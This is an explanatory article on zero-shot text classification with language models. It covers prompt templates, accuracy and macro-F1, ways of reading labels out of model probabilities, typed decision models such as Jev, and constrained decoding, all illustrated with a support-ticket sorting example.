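# Zero-shot classification with large language models: prompt templates, label sets and reliability

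## What is zero-shot classification with a language model?

Text classification is the task of assigning a piece of text to one of several categories, such as a news story to "sports", an email to "spam", or a customer's message to the team that can deal with it. Traditionally, people read hundreds or thousands of texts and labelled each with its category, and a program learned to reproduce their labels. In zero-shot classification, a user instead describes the categories in words, gives the description and the text to a general-purpose language model, and takes the model's answer as the label. The user supplies no labelled examples of the task and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that were set during training. The name plays on "one-shot learning", an older term from computer vision for learning a category from a single example.

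Zero-shot classification is attractive because it saves labelling. Training a model for one task typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. Aarab (2026) points out in *BTZSC* that the cost is often prohibitive when only experts can do the labelling. A zero-shot classifier needs a paragraph of instructions, plus one more line for each new category. But without examples to show where one category stops and the next begins, the model must rely on the wording of the instructions and what it learned about such words in earlier training.

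### A prompt and its parts

Suppose a software company wants to sort incoming support tickets among three teams. It could send a language model this text:

```
Sort the support ticket into exactly one category.

billing: charges, refunds, invoices and payment methods
technical: errors, crashes and features that do not work
account: logins, passwords, profile details and closures

Ticket: You took the March payment from my card twice.

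Answer with the category name only.
Category:
```

The whole text is the prompt. The sentence about the March payment is the input, which changes from ticket to ticket. The text around it is the prompt template, which stays the same. The three categories make up the label set, the list of answers the company will accept. Each category has a label name, such as "billing", and a label definition, which is the text after the colon. Many prompts leave out the definitions and include only the names.

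A language model handles such a text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a string of characters, often a whole common word and otherwise part of a word. The model has a fixed vocabulary, which can contain tens of thousands of tokens. For any sequence, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software picks a token based on those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

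Suppose that after the final "Category:", the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "billing", 0.15 to "account" and 0.05 to "technical". The remaining 0.10 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including "Billing" with a capital, "payment" and "The". Because the model's output isn't restricted to the three labels, the company has to add a readout, a procedure that turns the probabilities or the generated text into one label.

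### What "zero-shot" excludes

Zero-shot classification allows most of the training a language model receives before it is given a support ticket to classify. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to predict the next token across a huge body of text, 300 billion tokens in the case of GPT-3. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. If that dataset consists of support tickets with their correct labels, the result is a trained classifier and the method is no longer zero-shot.

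Labelled examples can also be included in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues call a prompt few-shot if it contains several solved cases (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments), one-shot if it contains one, and zero-shot if it contains only an instruction. They illustrate this with a translation task, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques. The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French:" followed by "cheese =>", and the one-shot prompt inserts "sea otter => loutre de mer" between them. Adding two solved tickets to the company's template would likewise make it few-shot. Brown and colleagues note that in older work "zero-shot transfer" sometimes meant only that the weights stayed fixed, even if the prompt contained solved cases.

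They also concede that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard". For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash might not know which columns to include without seeing a sample. The last two lines of the ticket prompt therefore specify in words the format that a solved example would have shown.

Instruction tuning makes it harder to say what counts as zero-shot. It fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model gets better at following instructions for other tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used 62 datasets, wrote ten templates for each and sorted the datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks. A ticket sorter built on such a model still counts as zero-shot if ticket sorting was not among the tuning tasks, but it is less clear how similar those tasks may be.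 Wei and colleagues applied a strict rule, treating a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had left out its entire cluster. To test a model on one sentiment dataset, they would need a version tuned without any sentiment data.

*Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) had made a similar distinction based on labelled data. Its "restrictive" definition allows a system to train on labelled texts for some of the categories, provided it must also classify texts into new ones. Its "wild" definition allows no labelled data for any category in the set. The company's prompt is zero-shot in the wild sense if we count only data the company itself supplied.

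It is hard to establish whether the model's developer kept to the same rule. Aarab avoided models whose documentation lists the test datasets among their supervised training targets, but warns that undocumented overlap may exist. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark texts from GPT-3's pretraining data, but a bug in their filter left some in. A high zero-shot score on a dataset that has been on the public web for ten years is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on a company's own tickets.

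### Errors and how to count them

For the ticket about the March payment, the model might return "payments" or a paragraph on how annoying double charges are. Neither is on the list of labels, so the routing software can't act on it. The model might also return "account", which is on the list but is the wrong label for this ticket. Software can catch the first kind of error by comparing the output with the list, but this check misses the second.

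Some tickets fit none of the labels. If a customer asks whether the company is hiring, "billing", "technical" and "account" are all wrong. Such a text is usually called an out-of-scope input, and a classifier that must pick from the list will get it wrong however good the model is. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an automated personal finance assistant that mistakes an out-of-scope question for one it supports and gives the customer an unrelated answer. A message saying that it could not help would have done less damage.

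Some tickets have two defensible labels. "I can't log in to download my invoice" could go to the account team or to billing, and only a label definition can settle which is correct. Researchers often remove such cases before testing. Yin and colleagues, for example, dropped about 4,000 texts with more than one label from an emotion dataset. This makes scoring less ambiguous, but it also makes the test somewhat easier than sorting a real inbox.

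The simplest score is accuracy, the share of inputs that receive the right label. It can be high even when the classifier fails on rare categories. Suppose staff have labelled 20 tickets, 14 as billing, 4 as technical and 2 as account. The classifier labels all the billing tickets and two of the technical ones correctly, but labels the other four tickets as billing. Its accuracy is 16 out of 20, or 80%, even though it mislabelled both account tickets.

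Macro-F1 exposes the problem. For each label, precision is the share of the tickets given that label which really belong to it, and recall is the share of the tickets belonging to it which the classifier found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Label | Tickets that belong | Tickets given the label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
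| billing | 14 | 18 | 14 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| technical | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| account | 2 | 0 | 0 | none | 0.000 | 0.000 |

By convention, F1 is zero for a label with no correct answers. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the last column, 0.514, so the account label counts as much as the billing label. Aarab makes it the main score for this reason and reports accuracy beside it because most published work does. But a handful of texts can change macro-F1 a lot. If the classifier had got just one of the two account tickets right, accuracy would have risen from 80% to 85% and macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.75.

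### Four datasets that recur

Researchers mostly test on public datasets whose correct labels people have already supplied. Four of them come up again and again.

- SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, each positive or negative. They come from a collection of 11,855 sentences that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, assembled with finer grades of sentiment; Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a suite of language tests, use the two-way split.
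- AG News contains the titles and short descriptions of news articles. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, took the four largest categories of a bigger corpus, with 1,900 test items in each. An earlier version of their paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists them as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.
- BANKING77 contains 13,083 customer queries to a bank, in 77 categories that partly overlap. It comes from Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*.
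- CLINC150, by Larson and colleagues, contains 22,500 requests to a digital assistant, in 150 categories across ten domains such as travel and banking, and a further 1,200 requests that fit none of them.

BANKING77 is the closest of these to the ticket example, and it shows that matching words can point to the wrong label. A message from a customer who has found a lost card and asks whether it still works belongs under "link to existing card", not "card lost". "Failed top-up" and "reverted top-up" are also separate categories. CLINC150 is the only one of the four that includes inputs with no right label, and these were laborious to gather. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the requests they received were out of scope.

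### How the method developed

Zero-shot classification is older than large language models. Yin and colleagues trace it to "dataless classification", a 2008 method that mapped texts and label names into a shared semantic space and chose the label that best matched the text. In 2019, they objected that ordinary trained classifiers convert labels into numbers. Once "billing" becomes category 0, the classifier can't use the word's meaning, so it can't assign texts to a category that had no training examples.

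Yin and colleagues addressed this by treating classification as textual entailment, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. They trained BERT, a language model of that period, on existing large collections of labelled entailment pairs. In the ticket example, the ticket would be the premise and "this text is about billing" would be one of three hypotheses. They built hypotheses from each label's name and from its dictionary definition, which for "sports" was "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition".

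Entailment still required special training. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, used what models had already learned in pretraining. They rewrote each input as a cloze question, a text with one gap, because some language models learn by filling in missing words. For AG News, one version put "Category:" and a gap in front of the article. A verbalizer assigned each label a single word ("World", "Sports", "Business" or "Tech"), and the word that best fitted the gap determined the label. Schick and Schütze mainly wanted to get more out of small labelled sets and went on to fine-tune their models, but the version without fine-tuning, which they ran for comparison, is zero-shot classification.

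The same approach worked with GPT-3, an ordinary left-to-right model given an instruction in plain language. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt. They also used meaningful words as the answers in two-way tasks, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

The prompt took roughly its present form with instruction-tuned models. Wei and colleagues added the list of permitted answers to the end of the prompt because comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can be misleading. A model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes "yes" itself look less likely than it should. The lines that name the three categories in the ticket prompt serve the same purpose as that list.

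The older methods are still in use. Aarab's comparison covers 38 models, including entailment models, instruction-tuned language models, and two kinds of system from search technology that score how well a text matches a label description.

The newest models for this task are typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller lists and generate no text. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) gives choosing a queue for a ticket as an example use, and traces the models' main components to earlier techniques, including cloze questions and GPT-3's scoring of answers. Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on the new models posted between 19 and 24 September. Nearly everything those papers report about Jev concerns a single version in its first days of use.

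## How is a category read out of the model?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and software can either read those probabilities directly or use them to generate text. The company with the support tickets can use several methods to turn this output into "billing", "technical" or "account", and the methods sometimes give different labels for the same model and prompt. In the formulas below, x is the prompt with the ticket filled in, and y₁, …, y_K are the K label names.

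### Generate text and match it

The company can let the model write an answer and then look for a label in it:

label = match(generate(x), {y₁, …, y_K})

At each step, the software usually picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). A matching program then compares the finished answer with the list of labels. This method needs only the model's text, so it works with any chat service, but it produces a label without a probability.

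Matching the model's answer to a category is harder than it looks, because the model may add words to the label. *What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026), an explainer on a third-party website, gives an example. The site asked Google's text model Gemini 3.8 Flash which team should handle a ticket about failed payouts, and the model wrote "Billing (handles payouts and payments)". An exact comparison with "billing" would reject that answer.

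Researchers extract the answer from a model's reply with a series of matching rules that run from strict to loose. For multiple-choice questions, the program in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, looks first for a letter in a box, then for a phrase like "the answer is", then for a lone letter at the end. If those fail, it tries weaker clues, such as the last letter from A to D in the reply. Looser rules catch more answers, but they also mistake other text for answers. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five sets of rules to five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and found that the choice of rules significantly changed the models' scores. One common rule tended to pick up the last capital letter in the text, whether or not it was meant as an answer.

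Some replies match no parsing rule, and researchers score them differently. The *SLMJury* program counts them as wrong. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, replaces them with a random option. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2023) replaces them with the most common category. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) makes the model choose again with every token blocked except the labels.

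These conventions can change a model's score by several points even when its replies are the same. Suppose 13 of 100 tickets get an unmatched reply, and the model labels 80 of the other 87 correctly. Accuracy is 80% if the company counts the unmatched replies as wrong. It rises to about 84% if the company assigns each of those tickets one of the three labels at random, and to about 89% if it labels them all "billing" and 70% of them are about billing.

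Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models to choose among five review topics, some with longer names such as "fashion accessories", and found that 13% of the outputs didn't follow the expected format. On tasks with two or three labels, the rate was below 1%. Those models are old, but newer ones don't always follow the format either. In *ABCD*, the strictest rule could read over 95% of the outputs of most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, so the rest were left to looser rules.

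### Compare the first tokens

The company can skip the generated text and look at the probabilities for the first token of the answer:

score(yᵢ) = P(first token of yᵢ | x)

The label with the highest score is chosen as the category. In the earlier example, the model gave "billing" 0.70, "account" 0.15 and "technical" 0.05, so the category is "billing". The model processes the prompt only once and doesn't generate any text. However, the company needs access to the token probabilities, which some hosted services don't provide.

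This readout can't separate labels that start with the same token. If the company split "account" into "account access" and "account closure", both would get the same score. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) compare such labels at the first token where they differ. Alternatively, the company could list the categories as A, B and C and compare the probabilities of the letters. Capitalization also affects the score, because "Billing" is a different token from "billing" and its probability doesn't count towards the label unless the company adds the two together.

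### Score the whole label

For label names of several tokens, the company can calculate the probability that the model would write the entire name. If yᵢ consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, this is the product

P(yᵢ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each further token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one, which tends to put long names at a disadvantage. Many researchers therefore normalise for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. This is the same as taking the nth root of the product:

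score(yᵢ) = exp((1/n) × log P(yᵢ | x)) = P(yᵢ | x)^(1/n)

The product of the token probabilities and the length-normalised score can give different labels. Suppose "refund" is one token with a probability of 0.20, and "payment failed" is two tokens, with a probability of 0.30 for "payment" and 0.50 for "failed" after "payment". The product for "payment failed" is 0.15, so "refund" wins. Length normalisation raises the score for "payment failed" to √0.15, or about 0.39, and leaves "refund" at 0.20, so "payment failed" wins. The normalised score measures how predictable the label's tokens are on average, not the probability of writing the whole label, so a name can score well because its second word is very likely to follow its first.

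### Score entailment for each label

An entailment model, the kind that Yin and colleagues used in 2019, tests one hypothesis per label. The label's score is the estimated probability that the ticket implies its hypothesis:

score(yᵢ) = P(entailed | ticket, hypothesis for yᵢ)

If the company needs exactly one label, it takes the one with the highest score. The model judges each hypothesis separately, so the scores don't have to sum to one. "I can't log in to download my invoice" could score 0.9 for both "account" and "billing", and a question about job openings could score close to zero for every label. This method requires one run of the model per label, or 77 runs for each customer query in BANKING77. Some programs also rescale the entailment scores to sum to one, which hides whether all the labels scored high or all scored low.

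### Use a typed decision head

Typed decision models can have a component built for choosing among options, called a head. Azizi and colleagues describe the one in LAYA and VON, two open implementations. The software writes the ticket, the question and the options into one input and places a special marker token at each option. The model processes the input once. At each marker, the head computes a single number zᵢ, the score of that option. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

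p(yᵢ | x) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_K/τ))

The temperature τ is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. If the scores for "billing", "technical" and "account" are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 with τ = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 with τ = 2. The temperature changes how confident the answer looks but doesn't change the order of the labels.

### What rescaling hides

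The softmax always produces probabilities that sum to one across the listed options. Software that reads token probabilities usually gets the same result by dividing each label's score by the sum of all the label scores:

p(yᵢ) = score(yᵢ) / (score(y₁) + … + score(y_K))

The table shows the effect on two messages: a question about an invoice and "Do you sell gift cards?", which belongs to none of the three teams.

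| Output | Invoice question, raw | Rescaled | Gift card question, raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.67 |
| technical | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| account | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| anything else | 0.63 | discarded | 0.9994 | discarded |

For the gift card question, the model put almost all its probability on outputs other than the three labels. The gap between "billing" and the other two was 0.0003. Rescaling raised the probability of "billing" to 0.67, which makes a guess look like a preference. If the company accepted every label with a rescaled probability above 0.6, it would send both messages to the billing team.

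To keep this information, the company can store the sum of the label probabilities before rescaling, which is 0.37 for the invoice question and 0.0006 for the gift cards. But a low sum doesn't prove that a message is out of scope. Most of the remaining 0.63 for the invoice question might be on "Billing" with a capital B, or on "The" as the start of a full sentence. A model that usually starts its answers with "The" would produce low sums even for ordinary tickets.

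A softmax head has no such sum to store. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of −4, −6 and −7 give the same output as 4, 2 and 1. The caller can therefore tell how the options compare, but not how well any of them fits.

### How often do readouts disagree?

When a prompt asks for one of the letters A to D and the most probable first token is one of them, greedy decoding starts with that letter, and comparing the four letters' first-token probabilities selects it too. The two methods can differ only if the model starts with something else, such as "Sure", or writes one letter and later gives another as its answer.

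Chat models often started their replies with something other than an option label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token probabilities with written answers on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used 414 survey questions on public issues, with the options in ten different orders, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They trained a separate classifier to identify the option chosen in each written answer. It was 99% accurate on labelled replies, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

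On the survey questions, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of these mismatches. The smallest model refused to answer about half of the survey questions, but the first-token readout could still yield an option for them. The same model also refused to answer every question in the "moral scenarios" subject of the knowledge test.

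The disagreement on MMLU shows which readout was costing accuracy:

| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For the smallest model, the two readouts gave different answers half the time but accuracy fell by only six points, so readouts with similar scores can still send many tickets to different teams. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them. Showing them a sample answer was less effective. With the sample "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instruction asked for a letter without a sample.

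*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions. Where the two readouts agreed, as they mostly did for one Mistral model, they were about equally robust. The models tested were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and opinion surveys provoke more refusals than support tickets do, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to a ticket sorter built on a current model. The company can measure its own rate by running both readouts on a few hundred tickets.

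Written answers aren't a perfect standard either, because the label still has to be extracted from them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared automatic extraction methods with human readers of the same replies. They report that prescribing an answer format makes the label easier to extract, but that a model can reason better when it writes freely. The automatic methods also tended to miss invalid answers, where a human would say that the model hadn't chosen any option.

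The disagreement between option probabilities and generated answers can disappear when a model is tuned to answer in the right format. Tang and Zheng report an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which reading the option letters' probabilities gave the same choice as greedy generation whenever the generated answer was valid. Reading probabilities improved accuracy only when the generated answer was invalid.

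### The typed decision interface

Typed decision models offer this kind of readout as a service. The caller sends a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions, each with its permitted answers. Tang and Zheng define the interface by three properties: the output covers exactly the options in the request, the model answers several questions about the same state in one run without one answer influencing another, and the intended output is the probabilities, which other software can compare with a threshold or use for ranking.

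The vendor's documentation, TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, lists three question types for Jev. "Choice" picks one item from a list and also returns a probability for each item and an overall confidence. "Score" rates the state on a scale whose levels the caller describes. "Noul" returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether a statement is true. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the name is short for Bernoulli. On the payout ticket that Gemini had answered in prose, Jev returned "billing" with a probability of 0.97. Jev took 0.45 seconds and Gemini took 1.38.

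The company could ask a Choice question with its three teams as the options, or three Noul questions, one for each team. Noul answers don't have to sum to one, so they resemble entailment scores and could all be low for the gift card question. Tang and Zheng cite one simulation of experiments on human populations in which asking about each option separately and then rescaling gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies much better than a single Choice question did.

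TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "*can't* hallucinate" and never makes a type error. A Choice answer is indeed always on the caller's list, so the company would no longer need matching rules. But the list restricts only the form of the answer, and Jev can still send a billing ticket to the account team.

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data. It describes the model as "neither small nor an LLM", and outsiders can observe only its inputs and outputs. Jev accepts up to 255 options per question and returns probabilities in steps of 0.01. It isn't fully deterministic. In one of the studies Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated an identical request.

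Larger vendors followed within weeks. In mid-October, Smith (2026) reported in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft had released Microsoft-Decision-1 for routing, classification and similar tasks. OpenAI made its Decisions API generally available on 22 October. The company built it with its language model GPT-6 Luna and advertises answers up to ten times faster than Luna gives through the ordinary interface (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Release*, found the API very similar to Jev, with the same three question types. It also accepts images. It costs 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for Jev, and neither service charges for output.

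Open versions are easier to study, and many are ordinary language models with a familiar readout. SemIf compares the probabilities that an unmodified model with 4 billion parameters assigns to the option letters. Another project, kev, adds a "pointer head", which compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of each option. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches at the payment company PayPal.

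A new output head must be trained to choose among options. Weng and colleagues trained a pointer head from scratch on two yes/no questions, then tested it on a question with eight options. It scored 14%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, even though the underlying model had 27 billion parameters. When they instead read option letters through the model's existing output layer, they needed no new parameters, and further training of the part that scores the letters brought no detectable benefit. They ran that comparison only once, so it could have missed a small gain. Using single letters also limits each run to 26 options.

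### Is a typed readout more accurate?

A typed decision model might beat a text model because it has a better readout, a better underlying model or more relevant training. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare it with an ordinary language model whose label probabilities they read directly, ideally one built from the same underlying model. Of the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 27 evaluate a model, and 21 of those lack such a comparison. If these 21 papers compare Jev with other models, those models have to write out their answer or state a probability in words. TypeSafe's own comparison software works the same way.

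Five papers compared a typed readout with label probabilities from an ordinary model or from the same underlying model, and none found a clear accuracy advantage for the typed readout. Yu and Yao trained a dedicated head and an ordinary output layer with the same data, underlying model and budget, and both reached an average accuracy of 0.761. Ren and colleagues measured how well scam-call detectors ranked scam calls above other calls, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The label-probability version scored 0.950, a matched typed version 0.972, and a combination of three typed models 0.974. Even the combination's lead over the label-probability version wasn't statistically significant. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison on social science labelling tasks, the open decision system with the highest median macro-F1 was an untrained 4-billion-parameter model read through its option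 letters.

Tang and Zheng conclude that the underlying model and its training on the task seem to matter more for accuracy than the kind of readout. Five papers can't show that all readouts are equivalent, and the result for scam calls is consistent with a small advantage. But on this evidence, a company that already has access to a good model's token probabilities has little reason to expect more correct labels from a typed head alone.

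Many of the results in papers reporting that Jev matches much larger models come from tests too easy to reveal a difference. In one test of 20 scientific choices, each repeated five times, Jev and five of the eleven language-model configurations in the comparison were correct all 100 times. On JudgeBench, a harder test of judging other models' answers, Jev scored 14.6 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

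The gains in speed and cost are clearer. Most of the papers that timed single requests to Jev found median response times between about 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several found fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of the strongest text models. Part of the speed can come from how a service handles requests, such as by sharing work between them. Yu and Yao's system for questions about images processes an image once and uses the result for every question about it. With 32 questions, this cut the time per question 8.9-fold compared with asking them one after another, but it made a single question slower. An ordinary label-probability readout could in principle use the same method.

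Twelve of the 27 papers in the audit give neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their main results. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader study, tested 21 models, including 16 open decision models with 0.4 to 31 billion parameters from developers such as Cloudflare and Perplexity. Two OpenAI models that reason before answering, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored highest overall, and the best decision models trailed Luna by about ten points. The open decision models answered within 0.3 seconds per task, tens of times faster than the two reasoning models. This ranking can help a company choose a product, but it can't show how much the typed head contributes, because the systems differ in size and training as well as readout.

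## Does restricting the output to the listed labels help or hurt?

The ticket prompt ends with "Answer with the category name only", but a language model can still write "payments" or a full sentence. The company can enforce its list with constrained decoding. At each step as the model generates its answer, this method blocks every token that couldn't lead to a permitted answer, so the only possible outputs are "billing", "technical" and "account". Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this makes the answers worse. Much of the disagreement comes from experiments that changed the prompt and the enforcement at the same time.

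### How masking works

An instruction is part of the prompt, so it changes the probabilities that the model calculates. Enforcement leaves the prompt and the model alone and changes what the software does with those probabilities. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. The software works out which tokens could come next, given the permitted answers and the tokens already written.
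2. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. This step is called masking.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the answer and starts again, until the answer is complete.

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer sum to one, so the software rescales them. If Zᵢ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i, a permitted token tᵢ gets

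P_masked(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) = P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) / Zᵢ

In the ticket example, the model gave "billing" 0.70, "account" 0.15 and "technical" 0.05, so Z₁ is 0.90. Masking removes the other 0.10, and "billing" rises to 0.78. Once the model has written "billing", the only permitted token is the marker that ends the answer, so the model can't add an explanation in brackets, as Gemini did with the payout ticket.

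Masking takes some computing time, but it can also save time when only one continuation is possible, because the software can write it without running the model. Geng and colleagues found that Guidance, which uses this shortcut, took about 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints. Two other programs, llama.cpp and Outlines, took 27 to 47. Those tests used long structured outputs, but the difference hardly matters for a label of one or two tokens.

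### Why masking can't make a permitted answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that masking is harmless under certain conditions. For a label y that consists of n tokens, multiplying the rescaled probabilities gives

P_masked(y | x) = P(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it can't exceed one, and dividing by it can't lower the right label's probability. That probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have written in place of one of the label's tokens.

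The proof holds only if the right answer is among the permitted ones. If the company leaves "account" off its list, masking sets its probability to zero, and every account ticket gets a wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues tested a milder case on film reviews. They asked four small models to answer "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked those two words and permitted only substitutes such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, even though a suitable substitute was always available.

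Faulty masking software can also block a correct answer. Geng and colleagues ran four open-source masking programs through a standard test suite for JSON Schema, a language for describing structured data. Each program wrongly blocked valid outputs in 5 to 18 of the suite's 45 feature categories. A plain list of labels is much simpler than most of those cases, but the company should still check that the software allows every label.

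The proof also requires that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Suppose the company switches to a new prompt when it turns on masking, and under that prompt the model gives "billing" 0.30, "account" 0.35 and "technical" 0.05. Masking raises "billing" from 0.30 to 0.43, in line with the proof. But "billing" had 0.70 under the old prompt, and "account" is now ahead. The new prompt caused the loss, although a before-and-after comparison would make the mask appear responsible.

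Even when both conditions hold, the proof covers only the probability of drawing the right answer when the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Most classifiers use greedy decoding instead. Masking raises the probability of wrong labels as well as the right one, sometimes by more, so greedy decoding can choose a wrong label.

With greedy decoding, masking does not change an answer that exactly matches one of the labels, because each of its tokens was both permitted and the most probable. Masking can therefore alter only replies that an exact comparison with the list would have rejected. It can still do worse than a lenient parser. Geng and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a model that writes "89,000" where the required answer is "89000". A parser that ignores commas would accept this reply, but a mask that blocks the comma could lead the model to write "890000"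 instead.

### Labels that span several tokens

Greedy masking can pick a less probable label when label names have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the company's labels are "refund request", "refund status" and "complaint". For one ticket, the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.10 as the first token and "complaint" 0.08. After "refund", it gives "request" 0.2 and "status" 0.1.

The mask leaves "refund" and "complaint" as the possible first tokens. Greedy decoding picks "refund", which has a probability of 0.10 against 0.08 for "complaint", and then picks "request". But the probability of writing "refund request" in full was 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02, a quarter of the 0.08 for "complaint".

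| Label | Probability without a mask | Rescaled over whole labels | Masked and rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| complaint | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| refund request | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| refund status | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The model gave "refund" a high probability mainly because of continuations that aren't on the list, such as "refund policy". These account for 0.7 of the probability after "refund". The mask can't exclude them at the first token, and at the second it removes them and divides their probability between "request" and "status". No label has become less likely, so the proof still holds, but the probability of "refund request" has grown more than eighteenfold and that of "complaint" less than sixfold.

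Park and colleagues pointed out this distortion in 2024. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) adapts one of their examples, in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rules permit 00000 and any string that starts with 1, 17 strings in all. The model gives each the same probability, so rescaling over whole strings makes that probability 1/17. With masking at each token, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because the model starts with 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros.

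To correct the distortion, the software has to consider what could follow each token. Park and colleagues multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without restrictions, would finish with a permitted output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance the expected future grammaticality. For the ticket, it is 0.3 after "refund" and 1 after "complaint". The products are 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.08 × 1 = 0.08, so "complaint" now scores higher. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives "complaint" a probability of 0.73, the same as rescaling over whole labels.

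Long outputs such as computer code have too many possible continuations to check, so this chance can only be estimated. Park and colleagues' method generates outputs, records the invalid ones and subtracts their probability before trying again. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this method becomes slow when the model can go wrong in many ways, because it has to encounter each error before excluding it.

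When the list of labels is short, the company can calculate the probability of every whole label, as described in the previous section, and choose the most probable one, so it doesn't need to estimate anything. It can also use a different single token for each label, such as the letters A, B and C, because the two ways of rescaling then give the same result.

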